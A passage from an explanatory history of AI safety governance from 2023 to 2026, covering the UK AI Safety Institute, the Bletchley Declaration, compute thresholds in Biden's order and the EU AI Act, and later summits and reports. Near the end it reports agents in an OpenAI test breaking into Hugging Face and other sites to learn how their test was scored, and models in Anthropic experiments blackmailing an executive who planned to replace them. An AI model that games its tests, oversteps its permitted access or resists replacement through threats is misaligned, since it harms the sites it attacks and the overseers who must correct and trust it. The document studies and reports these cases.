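Sunak had announced in the speech that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute, and it launched on 2 November, the second day of the summit. Hogarth's taskforce became the Institute, a change that the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described as putting the taskforce on a permanent footing. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the taskforce's safety research would move to the Institute, while the search for public-sector uses of AI would stay in the department.

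Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the plan to Parliament in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). She wanted to move the discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical" and towards the scientific. The Institute's mission was "to minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test models, research safety, and share what they learned with other governments, companies and the public.

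The first tests would cover misuse, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. For loss of control, the staff would check, for example, whether a model could deceive the people in charge, copy itself, or adapt when people try to intervene. They might also track whether AI could help build more powerful AI. These questions are much better than asking whether AI threatens humanity, because experiments can at least begin to answer them.

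Sunak had told the public that the government would keep them safe, but Donelan's department acknowledged that tests might not reveal everything a model could do or prove that its safeguards worked. The Institute's job was to give warning. It was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would have no responsibility for decisions about release. Companies would share information voluntarily. If the Institute's staff found that a new model could copy itself to other computers and hide from its developers, they could warn the company and ministers, but the company could release the model anyway, and no AI law gave ministers the power to stop it.

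### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit opened on 1 November with about 100 guests from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. That day, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya, but not Russia.

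The governments declared that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that people did not fully understand these models' abilities. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

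The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". "Catastrophic" can describe much less severe harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week, and "potential" does not specify how likely the harm is. A government that privately agreed with LeCun could have signed. Even so, the declaration was an advance on the Security Council debate in July, which ended without any agreement, because the United States and China had now both accepted in writing that AI might unintentionally cause a catastrophe.

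The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration accepted no duties under it. They "resolve" to cooperate, "affirm" that safety matters, and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous abilities, in whatever way suits the context. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, but set no test for developers to pass and no limit on training. Each country's policies could differ to suit its circumstances. The declaration also asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation" approach, a phrase from the title of Britain's own white paper.

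China was the most disputed guest. Sunak's predecessor Liz Truss had urged him to withdraw the invitation. He replied in his speech that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He was right if the danger was loss of control, because a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten Britain as much as one from an American laboratory. Truss's objection was stronger for misuse, because discussing how AI might help with cyberattacks could inform a rival. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the opening session that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, a point Xi Jinping had made two weeks earlier.

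### Testing without China

China was not part of the more practical agreement reached the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists as participants ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that governments should ensure that outsiders tested frontier models before and after release. The tests would cover national security, public safety and harm to society.

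This went further than the American voluntary commitments of July, in which companies had promised to have their own models tested, because governments now claimed a role in the testing. But governments said only that they "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and that they would share results where safe and appropriate. Nobody promised to delay a model that failed. Like the American commitments, the agreement is tied to release, so it could miss a model that became dangerous before then.

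The statement gives each government the main role in testing models developed in its own country. For most of the leading models, that meant the United States. The British testers therefore depended on American companies for access, and on an American government that was setting up its own institute. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records a further difficulty that one or more participants raised in the first day's round-table discussions. Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download, so a test after release would come too late.

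Sunak had also proposed an international panel of experts, modelled on the climate panel, to report on the state of AI science. The countries at the summit agreed to a report, and the British government asked Bengio to lead the writing, with help from a group of academics and advice from a panel drawn from the attending countries. The writers would summarise existing research without recommending policies.

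The report that Bengio was chosen to lead was probably the most useful result of Bletchley for politicians who could not choose between experts. Its writers had to agree on a text, so they would need to work out which of their disagreements were about facts, and ministers could then see what nobody disputed. Bengio was eminent but not neutral, since he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. The advisory panel offered some protection against a one-sided report. The larger problem, which the panel could not solve, was that the report would be only as good as the research it summarised, and the discussion paper had just shown how little research there was.

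### Harris, and the people who were not invited

Kamala Harris represented the United States at the summit, but first gave a speech on 1 November at the American embassy in London. She accepted that AI might enable huge cyberattacks or bioweapons that endangered millions of lives, and said that people called such threats "existential" because they could endanger humanity. But if a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

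Harris used "existential" to describe the ruin of somebody's life, whereas for the signatories of the extinction statement it meant the end of humanity. The difference matters for policy because a court can free the young father and compensate him, at least in part, but nobody could repair an extinction. But people were already suffering the harms she described, so no one had to estimate their probability, and that was a strong enough reason to act on them without calling them existential. Her examples closely resembled those in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights a year earlier, so the American position had changed less than her use of the word suggests. She did also announce an American AI Safety Institute, which, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted, would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

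British critics made a similar complaint about the guest list. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the event a missed opportunity in a letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. They told Sunak that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI in favour of a few large companies. They argued that people were already losing jobs or being refused loans because of algorithms, and that small firms and artists were being squeezed out.

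The complaint described the summit accurately. Some campaigners and academics attended, but the trade unions' federation did not, and ten AI businesses had seats at the session on testing. Sunak did not help his case by interviewing Elon Musk on stage on the evening of 2 November. But the summit was about frontier models, and few trade unionists could have said whether such a model might copy itself. They could have said a good deal about the first kind of loss of control in the discussion paper, in which organisations gradually hand decisions to AI systems and cannot easily take them back, because workers usually see that happen before ministers do.

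### Two parliamentary committees

Members of Parliament had already disagreed with Sunak about waiting. On 31 August the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report on governing AI that listed twelve challenges, among them bias, privacy, copyright and jobs. Under the twelfth, the existential challenge, the committee noted that some people considered AI a major threat to human life and wrote that, if this was a possibility, governance had to protect national security. The committee did not try to judge whether the threat was real.

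They wanted the government to introduce a "tightly-focussed" AI bill in November, because it would probably be the last chance to legislate before a general election. Otherwise, they feared, other countries' rules would become the standard before Britain had any. This argument does not depend on whether AI could cause extinction, and Sunak did not answer it in his speech. A government can learn more by waiting, but other countries may set the rules in the meantime. The King's Speech of 7 November, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, contained no general AI bill.

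On the day the Institute opened, Baroness Stowell, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, received a letter explaining how the taskforce would become permanent, Donelan's (2023) *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The committee came closer than others to saying how likely the risks were. In its report on large language models, published on 2 February 2024, it wrote that it was "almost certain" that existential risks would not manifest within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within the next decade. It treated catastrophic risks separately, defining them as thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It thought those unlikely within three years but would not rule them out.

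The dates make this more useful than any of the government's own statements, because "unlikely" means little without a time period. A danger can be negligible next year and serious by 2040. The members also accepted that there were no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable rise in AI's abilities, so it is not obvious what they expected to see if they were wrong. It is also unclear whether a risk "manifests" when a disaster happens or when a system capable of causing one arrives, which might be years earlier.

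In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged it almost certain that existential risks from AI would not materialise by February 2027, and highly likely that they would not by February 2034. It concluded that ministers should keep watching for these risks but should not let them distract from opportunities and more immediate dangers. It also thought the government had recently become too narrowly concerned with high-stakes safety. If the committee was using the intelligence analysts' scale, "highly likely" would mean 80% to 90%, which leaves a 10% to 20% chance of an existential risk within ten years. Few governments would treat even a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster as a distraction, so the committee must have had a much smaller number in mind.

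## Computing power as a measure of danger in the first binding rules

Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a limit on training compute would be easier to write into law than the definition he preferred, which was based on dangerous abilities. With no agreed way to measure such abilities, Joe Biden and the European Union had both settled for the easier definition by the end of the year. Each placed legal duties on developers who trained a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Biden's threshold was 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's 10²⁵.

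### Biden's reporting rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what it can do. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

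The last example is loss of control, which Biden's spokespeople had barely mentioned in public. An official could not use this definition to decide whether an unfinished model was dangerous, so Biden told the commerce secretary to set technical conditions and issued temporary ones himself. The temporary conditions covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

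Companies developing such models, or planning to, had to tell the government about:

- training runs that were planned or under way, and how they were protecting them from attackers
- who held the model weights and how they were guarding them
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons or copy itself.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Biden also ordered the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines.

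The testing promise in July's voluntary commitments had applied to major public releases, whereas Biden's order applied to training that had not yet begun. The order nearly granted one of the pause letter's smaller requests, that governments track highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power. But Biden claimed no power to stop a training run, so a company that found its model could copy itself had to report the result and could then continue.

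Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The Act let him proceed without waiting for Congress, which was still in the early stages of debating AI. The defence argument was reasonable, since a government has an interest in knowing who holds a system that might help build a weapon. The objection is that Congress wrote the Act during the Korean War to secure supplies such as steel, and a president who uses it to supervise software research avoids a debate that legislators ought to have. A president can also revoke a predecessor's executive order, as Donald Trump did with this one on his first day back in office.

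### What officials said had persuaded him

Biden's aides told the Associated Press how he had become interested in AI. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that his science advisers and his Cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings, and that a session to finish the order, scheduled for 30 minutes, lasted 70. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of sound.

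One weekend at Camp David, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

The film was not evidence about real AI systems, and it probably did not cause the order, since it opened on 12 July and the White House was already saying by 21 July that it was drafting one. The fake images and voices had a clearer effect, because Boak and O'Brien linked them to Biden's emphasis on labelling AI-generated material. None of the aides they quoted explained where the figure of 10²⁶ came from. The aides also had a reason to describe Biden as curious and energetic on the day he signed the order.

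Like Senator Blumenthal with his cloned voice, Biden seems to have learned most from demonstrations he could judge for himself. Such demonstrations work well for showing the risk of fraud, but nobody could show him a real system escaping human control, and the only example in his aides' account was fictional.

### Parliament's rules for every foundation model

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not cover foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe how national governments then began to add duties for general-purpose AI. France led this work while it chaired their negotiations in 2022, which fits poorly with what it did the following year.

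In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). A new Article 28b contained the rules for foundation models that MEPs had promised in April. It placed duties on providers of any AI model "trained on broad data at scale" that people could adapt to many tasks, a definition quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Before putting a model on the market, providers would have to show, through suitable design and testing, that they had dealt with foreseeable risks.

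This version had no compute threshold, so a small start-up's model would have had the same basic duties as GPT-4. The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, called the duties extremely far-reaching and warned that companies would probably have had to withdraw models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 immediately.

By late October, negotiators for Parliament and the national governments were close to a compromise in which the heaviest duties would apply only to the most powerful models. They still had to define "most powerful". The governments wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the law taking effect. Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself, because so much depended on it.

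### The case against binding rules

On 9 November France and Germany, supported by Italy, rejected any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that when he left the room, he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

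Nine days later the three countries circulated a non-paper, an informal document used in negotiations, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (Governments of Italy, France and Germany, 2023). They argued that the danger comes from how people apply AI and not from the technology. The same model can draft a birthday message or screen job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French start-up Mistral, compared a foundation model to the programming language C (quoted in Willison, 2023). People can write malware in C, he said, but governments ban the malware and do not regulate the language.

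The three governments also opposed "un-tested norms", which was probably their best argument. British officials had written weeks earlier that AI safety testing had no established standards. A legal duty to pass a test is unfair if nobody knows what a good test is. A bad rule might also have stayed in European law for years, since the EU changes its laws slowly.

Their third argument was about competition. OpenAI and Google could afford large compliance departments, while Mistral was less than a year old. The three governments still opposed different rules for different sizes of model, even though such rules could have exempted smaller companies. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that they worried customers would trust European providers less if those providers did not have to follow the same rules as large American companies.

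They proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Every developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. A public body could check the cards, but nobody would face a penalty at first. The EU would consider sanctions only if developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct and failed to correct the problem.

### The case for them

Supporters of Parliament's version thought that regulating uses would not work for a technology that has so many. *A law for foundation models*, an article published by the OECD, pointed out that people can use a foundation model for countless purposes its developers never foresaw. Any list of risky uses would therefore be incomplete. The developer is also usually the only company with the data, weights and computing power to find and repair a flaw. If the law covered only uses, a small European firm that built a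 hiring tool on GPT-4 could be liable for a defect it could not inspect.

Mensch's comparison with C is weak on this point because a model trained on biology papers, unlike a programming language, may supply knowledge about viruses that its user lacks. Regulating uses would do even less about loss of control, because a model could copy itself out of a laboratory before anyone had used it.

Voss replied to the three governments that even minimal self-regulation would need to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for users, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". Meyer (2023) quotes him in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* and describes the interests on the other side. Germany was promoting its own AI company, Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the previous year,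 led Mistral's lobbying.

These ties help to explain why the governments changed position so late, but they don't show that what the governments wrote was wrong. The argument about untested norms is an objection to making developers pass a test. It is a much weaker objection to making them run tests and report the results, and the three governments had themselves suggested that model cards include red-team results. By late November the two sides agreed on much of what developers should disclose, and disagreed mainly about whether anyone could punish a developer who refused.

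### The December compromise

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November that kept two levels of duty. The higher level would depend on "systemic risk", which would at first be measured by computing power. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December after almost 40 hours of talks, according to DataEthics.eu's *How the EU became world champion in democratic regulation of artificial intelligence*.

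Article 51 of the final Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The threshold is in the law itself, as Parliament had wanted, but the Commission can change it without a new law, which is close to what the governments had asked for in October.

Providers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

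- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it behave harmfully
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, a new body within the Commission
- protect the model and its equipment against attack.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions systemic risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale discrimination and disinformation, and "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". The same computing threshold therefore triggers duties about both present harms and loss of control, although it was chosen to measure neither.

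Crossing the threshold creates a presumption, which the provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data and the number of business users. Officials can therefore correct the classification of some models that the threshold misclassifies, if they notice the errors.

Three days after the agreement, Macron attacked it at an event in Toulouse. He said Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He also objected that British companies would not face the same restrictions. He said Europe would have to look at the rules again if it lost pioneering companies because of them.

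Macron's argument was stronger as a forecast than as a complaint about 2023. By most outside estimates, GPT-4 and perhaps Google's new Gemini were the only released models above 10²⁵ operations at the time, so the heavier duties applied to Mistral's American rivals when they sold in Europe, but not to Mistral. But a European start-up that caught up would cross the threshold just as it began to compete, and would have to pay for evaluations and lawyers from a much smaller budget than Google's. Macron was also more specific than most leaders that year about what would change his mind, since the number of companies that leave can be counted. France still voted for the law in February 2024, when the member states approved it unanimously.

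### How to count the operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model after seeing the right answer. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

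Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The result is nearly four times the European threshold but only 38% of the American one. The EU therefore presumed that the model posed a systemic risk, while the US did not require Meta to report it. This difference came from where each government had set its threshold, not from one measuring a danger that the other had missed. Neither had much evidence for its choice.

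*Training compute thresholds*, a study for the Commission, describes this method and a second one based on hardware, in which an auditor multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and the time they ran. For example, 16,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 70 days. An inspector can use one method to check the other. Both are harder to apply to complicated designs. When a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, for instance, the formula should include only those active parameters.

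### Why lawmakers chose it

Developers have to plan a training run before paying for it, so they know roughly how much compute it will use before the model exists. No one can test a model for dangerous abilities that early. This made compute an especially useful measure for anyone who feared, as the pause letter's signatories did, that the danger might begin during training.

Compute is also difficult to hide. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a large building and a large power supply, all of which generate invoices. A company could lie far more easily about what its model can do than about whether it had rented a data centre for three months.

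Compute is related to a model's ability. Larger training runs had produced more capable models for a decade, and OpenAI had predicted part of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The threshold also exempts developers who are unlikely to build the most capable systems. The Commission put the cost of a training run at 10²⁵ operations in the tens of millions of euros, which is too much for nearly every university and small firm.

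These are good reasons to use compute to decide whom to question first, but weaker reasons to treat it as a measure of danger, because a very large model may be harmless and more compute brings greater ability only on average.

### Where the number misleads

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Dario Amodei had told the Senate that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023, the threshold for Biden's reporting rule, would need only 10²⁵ by early 2027. A developer could then build an equally capable model while staying well below the threshold.

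DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, showed how quickly this could happen. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. That puts DeepSeek-V3 below the European line, yet DeepSeek reported that it did better on most of the tests the company used than Llama, which is above the line.

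Developers also began to use compute differently. In 2023 most of it went into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies later put much more into post-training, which can teach a model to reason through a problem in steps. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was nonetheless more capable, so an official who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had gained more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from pre-training a bigger one.

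OpenAI had not published either figure, and Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, so this may have been a brief exception to the trend. Counting post-training compute towards the total also solves part of the problem, but it leaves out the computing power used to run the finished model. A model may solve problems in an hour that it cannot solve in a minute. Commission officials accepted that some models below the threshold might pose systemic risks because of their reach or "scaffolding", meaning the tools and programs that people build around a model.

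Some small models may be dangerous because of their subject. Biden's lower threshold for models trained on biological data suggests that his officials knew this. ESM3, a protein-design model released in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. Its developers removed some data about viruses before training it. Biden set no lower threshold for chemistry or hacking, and the EU set none for any subject.

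Altering an existing model may take very little compute. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule protects small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it does not reliably identify dangerous changes.

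### Whether the line should move up or down

The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations grew quickly. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by mid-2025, compared with one or two when negotiators chose the figure. Some companies have asked the EU to raise the threshold, complaining that it is too blunt and now covers too many models.

Whether they are right depends on the threshold's purpose, and the AI Act gives two purposes for a single number. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced current models, as the definition of systemic risk suggests, has to rise as developers use more compute. But if the aim is to catch any model that could help somebody make a weapon, the threshold should fall, because that ability takes less compute every year and is no safer once better models appear.

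The Act's compute threshold had not changed by September 2026, according to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission has instead tried to close gaps in how it applies. Under its 2025 guidelines, a provider that makes a smaller model from a larger one must count the compute used to make the larger one, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

| Rule | Threshold | Position in October 2026 |
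|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California and New York kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's executive order after the order was revoked. California's legislators counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving computation to post-training. Both states reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is even easier to check than compute, but it is less closely related to danger. A company with little revenue but enough investment could train a model above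 the threshold and avoid most of the duties.

The United States has no binding federal threshold. A 2026 federal order created a category of "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight as voluntary, without licences or approval before release. Californian officials must start recommending updates to their state's definition in January 2027. They will have far more test results than Biden's officials had in 2023, and could recommend a definition based on what a model can do, as Altman preferred.

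## How governments treated the same warnings from 2024 to late 2026

Six months after Bletchley, Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul. It dealt with what a company should do if its own tests show that a model is dangerous, which the first summit had left open. On 21 May 2024 sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

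The American commitments of July 2023 contained no such rule. The Seoul promise also covered development, so it could in principle stop a training run. But each company set its own limits, and no government could punish a company for raising them.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared limits. They listed an AI system's ability to evade human oversight and to copy itself without permission among the abilities that might pose severe risks. Their list was more specific about loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul.

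Politics then changed faster than the evidence about AI's dangers. Sunak lost a general election in July 2024, and Donald Trump won the American presidency in November.

### New governments and other aims

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

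None of these reasons concerns the size of the danger. Trump had told Fox Business in February 2024 that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", though he was mostly worried about faked videos. His revocation also ended the requirement that companies report large training runs, which had been a small burden on them and had given officials some early warning. A president who thought the danger was exaggerated could have kept that requirement and used the reports to support his view.

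Vice President J. D. Vance explained the administration's thinking at the next summit, in Paris, on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said governments should ask whether safety rules requested by a large established company would benefit the public or the company. Critics of the extinction statement had made the same charge of regulatory capture in 2023.

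About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain seems to have wanted more attention to at least some dangers, whereas Vance objected that danger was getting too much attention.

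Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. He presented the change as part of a plan to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

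The Institute went on studying loss of control, although its new name looked like a retreat from the warnings of 2023, and that summer it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. But Kyle had narrowed its work on present harms, so the critics who had complained that talk of extinction crowded out concern about discrimination had better grounds in 2025 than in 2023. The United States made a similar change in June, when it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

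Labour had also promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration.

By their own account, these politicians gave more weight to competition, growth and avoiding regulatory capture than to the warnings. None of them claimed to have better evidence that people would keep control of AI. They probably also thought the danger was small or distant, since somebody who seriously expected a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction would be unlikely to rank it below economic growth. They never stated an estimate, so nobody could ask what it was based on.

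### Two attempts at shared evidence

The full *International AI Safety Report* was published on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before Vance spoke, and gave governments a common account of the science. Yoshua Bengio had agreed to lead the report after Bletchley, and an interim version had appeared before the Seoul summit. Ninety-six experts contributed to the full report. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated its advisory panel.

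The 2025 International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It reported a broad consensus that existing systems could not cause this, but experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

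This was a better answer than British officials had given in October 2023, when they wrote that "many experts" thought existential risk "highly unlikely". A minister could now see that the experts agreed about current models but disagreed about future ones. The report still could not establish which experts were right, and was not meant to.

The next edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed, came out on 3 February 2026. It again concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but said they were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which meant testers could miss a dangerous ability. The Government Office for Science had described this problem in 2023, in a fictional scenario for 2030. According to TIME, the United States declined to back the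 2026 edition.

Both Sunak and von der Leyen had wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where government delegates approve the summary of each major report line by line. This is slow, and critics say it makes the language cautious, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it. Bengio and his writers had the final say over their text, so they could publish every year and write more freely. But a government that disliked the result could withhold its support.

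The United Nations came closer to the climate model in membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel has a much broader mandate from governments than Bengio's report, but governments do not approve its text line by line either.

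Climate scientists also agree on how to measure temperature and carbon dioxide, while neither AI group has comparable measurements. The AI experts could agree that a model had failed a particular test, but not on how much that result reduced the chance of losing control.

### What the incidents of 2026 added

In 2023 nobody could point to an AI system that had acted against its developers' wishes outside a laboratory. That changed in the summer of 2026 with agents, AI programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July a large number of agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. OpenAI had been running the agents in a cybersecurity test. They also broke into other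 websites, including an Australian government portal, and other companies then reported similar incidents, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. This was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

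The incidents strongly support one of the four steps in the loss-of-control argument, that developers cannot reliably set a system's goals, since OpenAI had not wanted its agents to attack another company. They are weaker evidence for another step, that a capable system will resist correction. An agent that breaks into a website to improve its score has ignored a limit, but it has not necessarily tried to avoid being switched off. OpenAI did contain the agents, so people had not lost control in the sense that Bengio's writers meant. Still, it is hard to correct a system quickly if you don't know for a week what it has done.

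Meanwhile, laboratory work had produced some evidence on resistance. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies managed email for a fictional firm. Some of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, and they knew of no such case in real use. In 2023 this step in the argument had rested mainly on reasoning about what a good planner would do, but by 2026 experiments also supported it, though under artificial conditions.

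| What governments lacked in 2023 | What they had by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A real case of AI systems acting outside their permitted limits | Several, which the companies disclosed themselves |
| Test results for dangerous abilities across generations of models | Some. Britain's Institute reported that success on its self-copying tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025 |
| A test of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology | One randomised trial, using models from mid-2025, with no clear overall benefit |
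| Tests that can show a model is safe | Still none, and models had become better at recognising tests |
| Agreement among experts on the chance of extinction | Still none. AI Impacts' median rose from 5% in its October 2023 survey to 10% in its December 2024 survey, and the answers remained widely spread |

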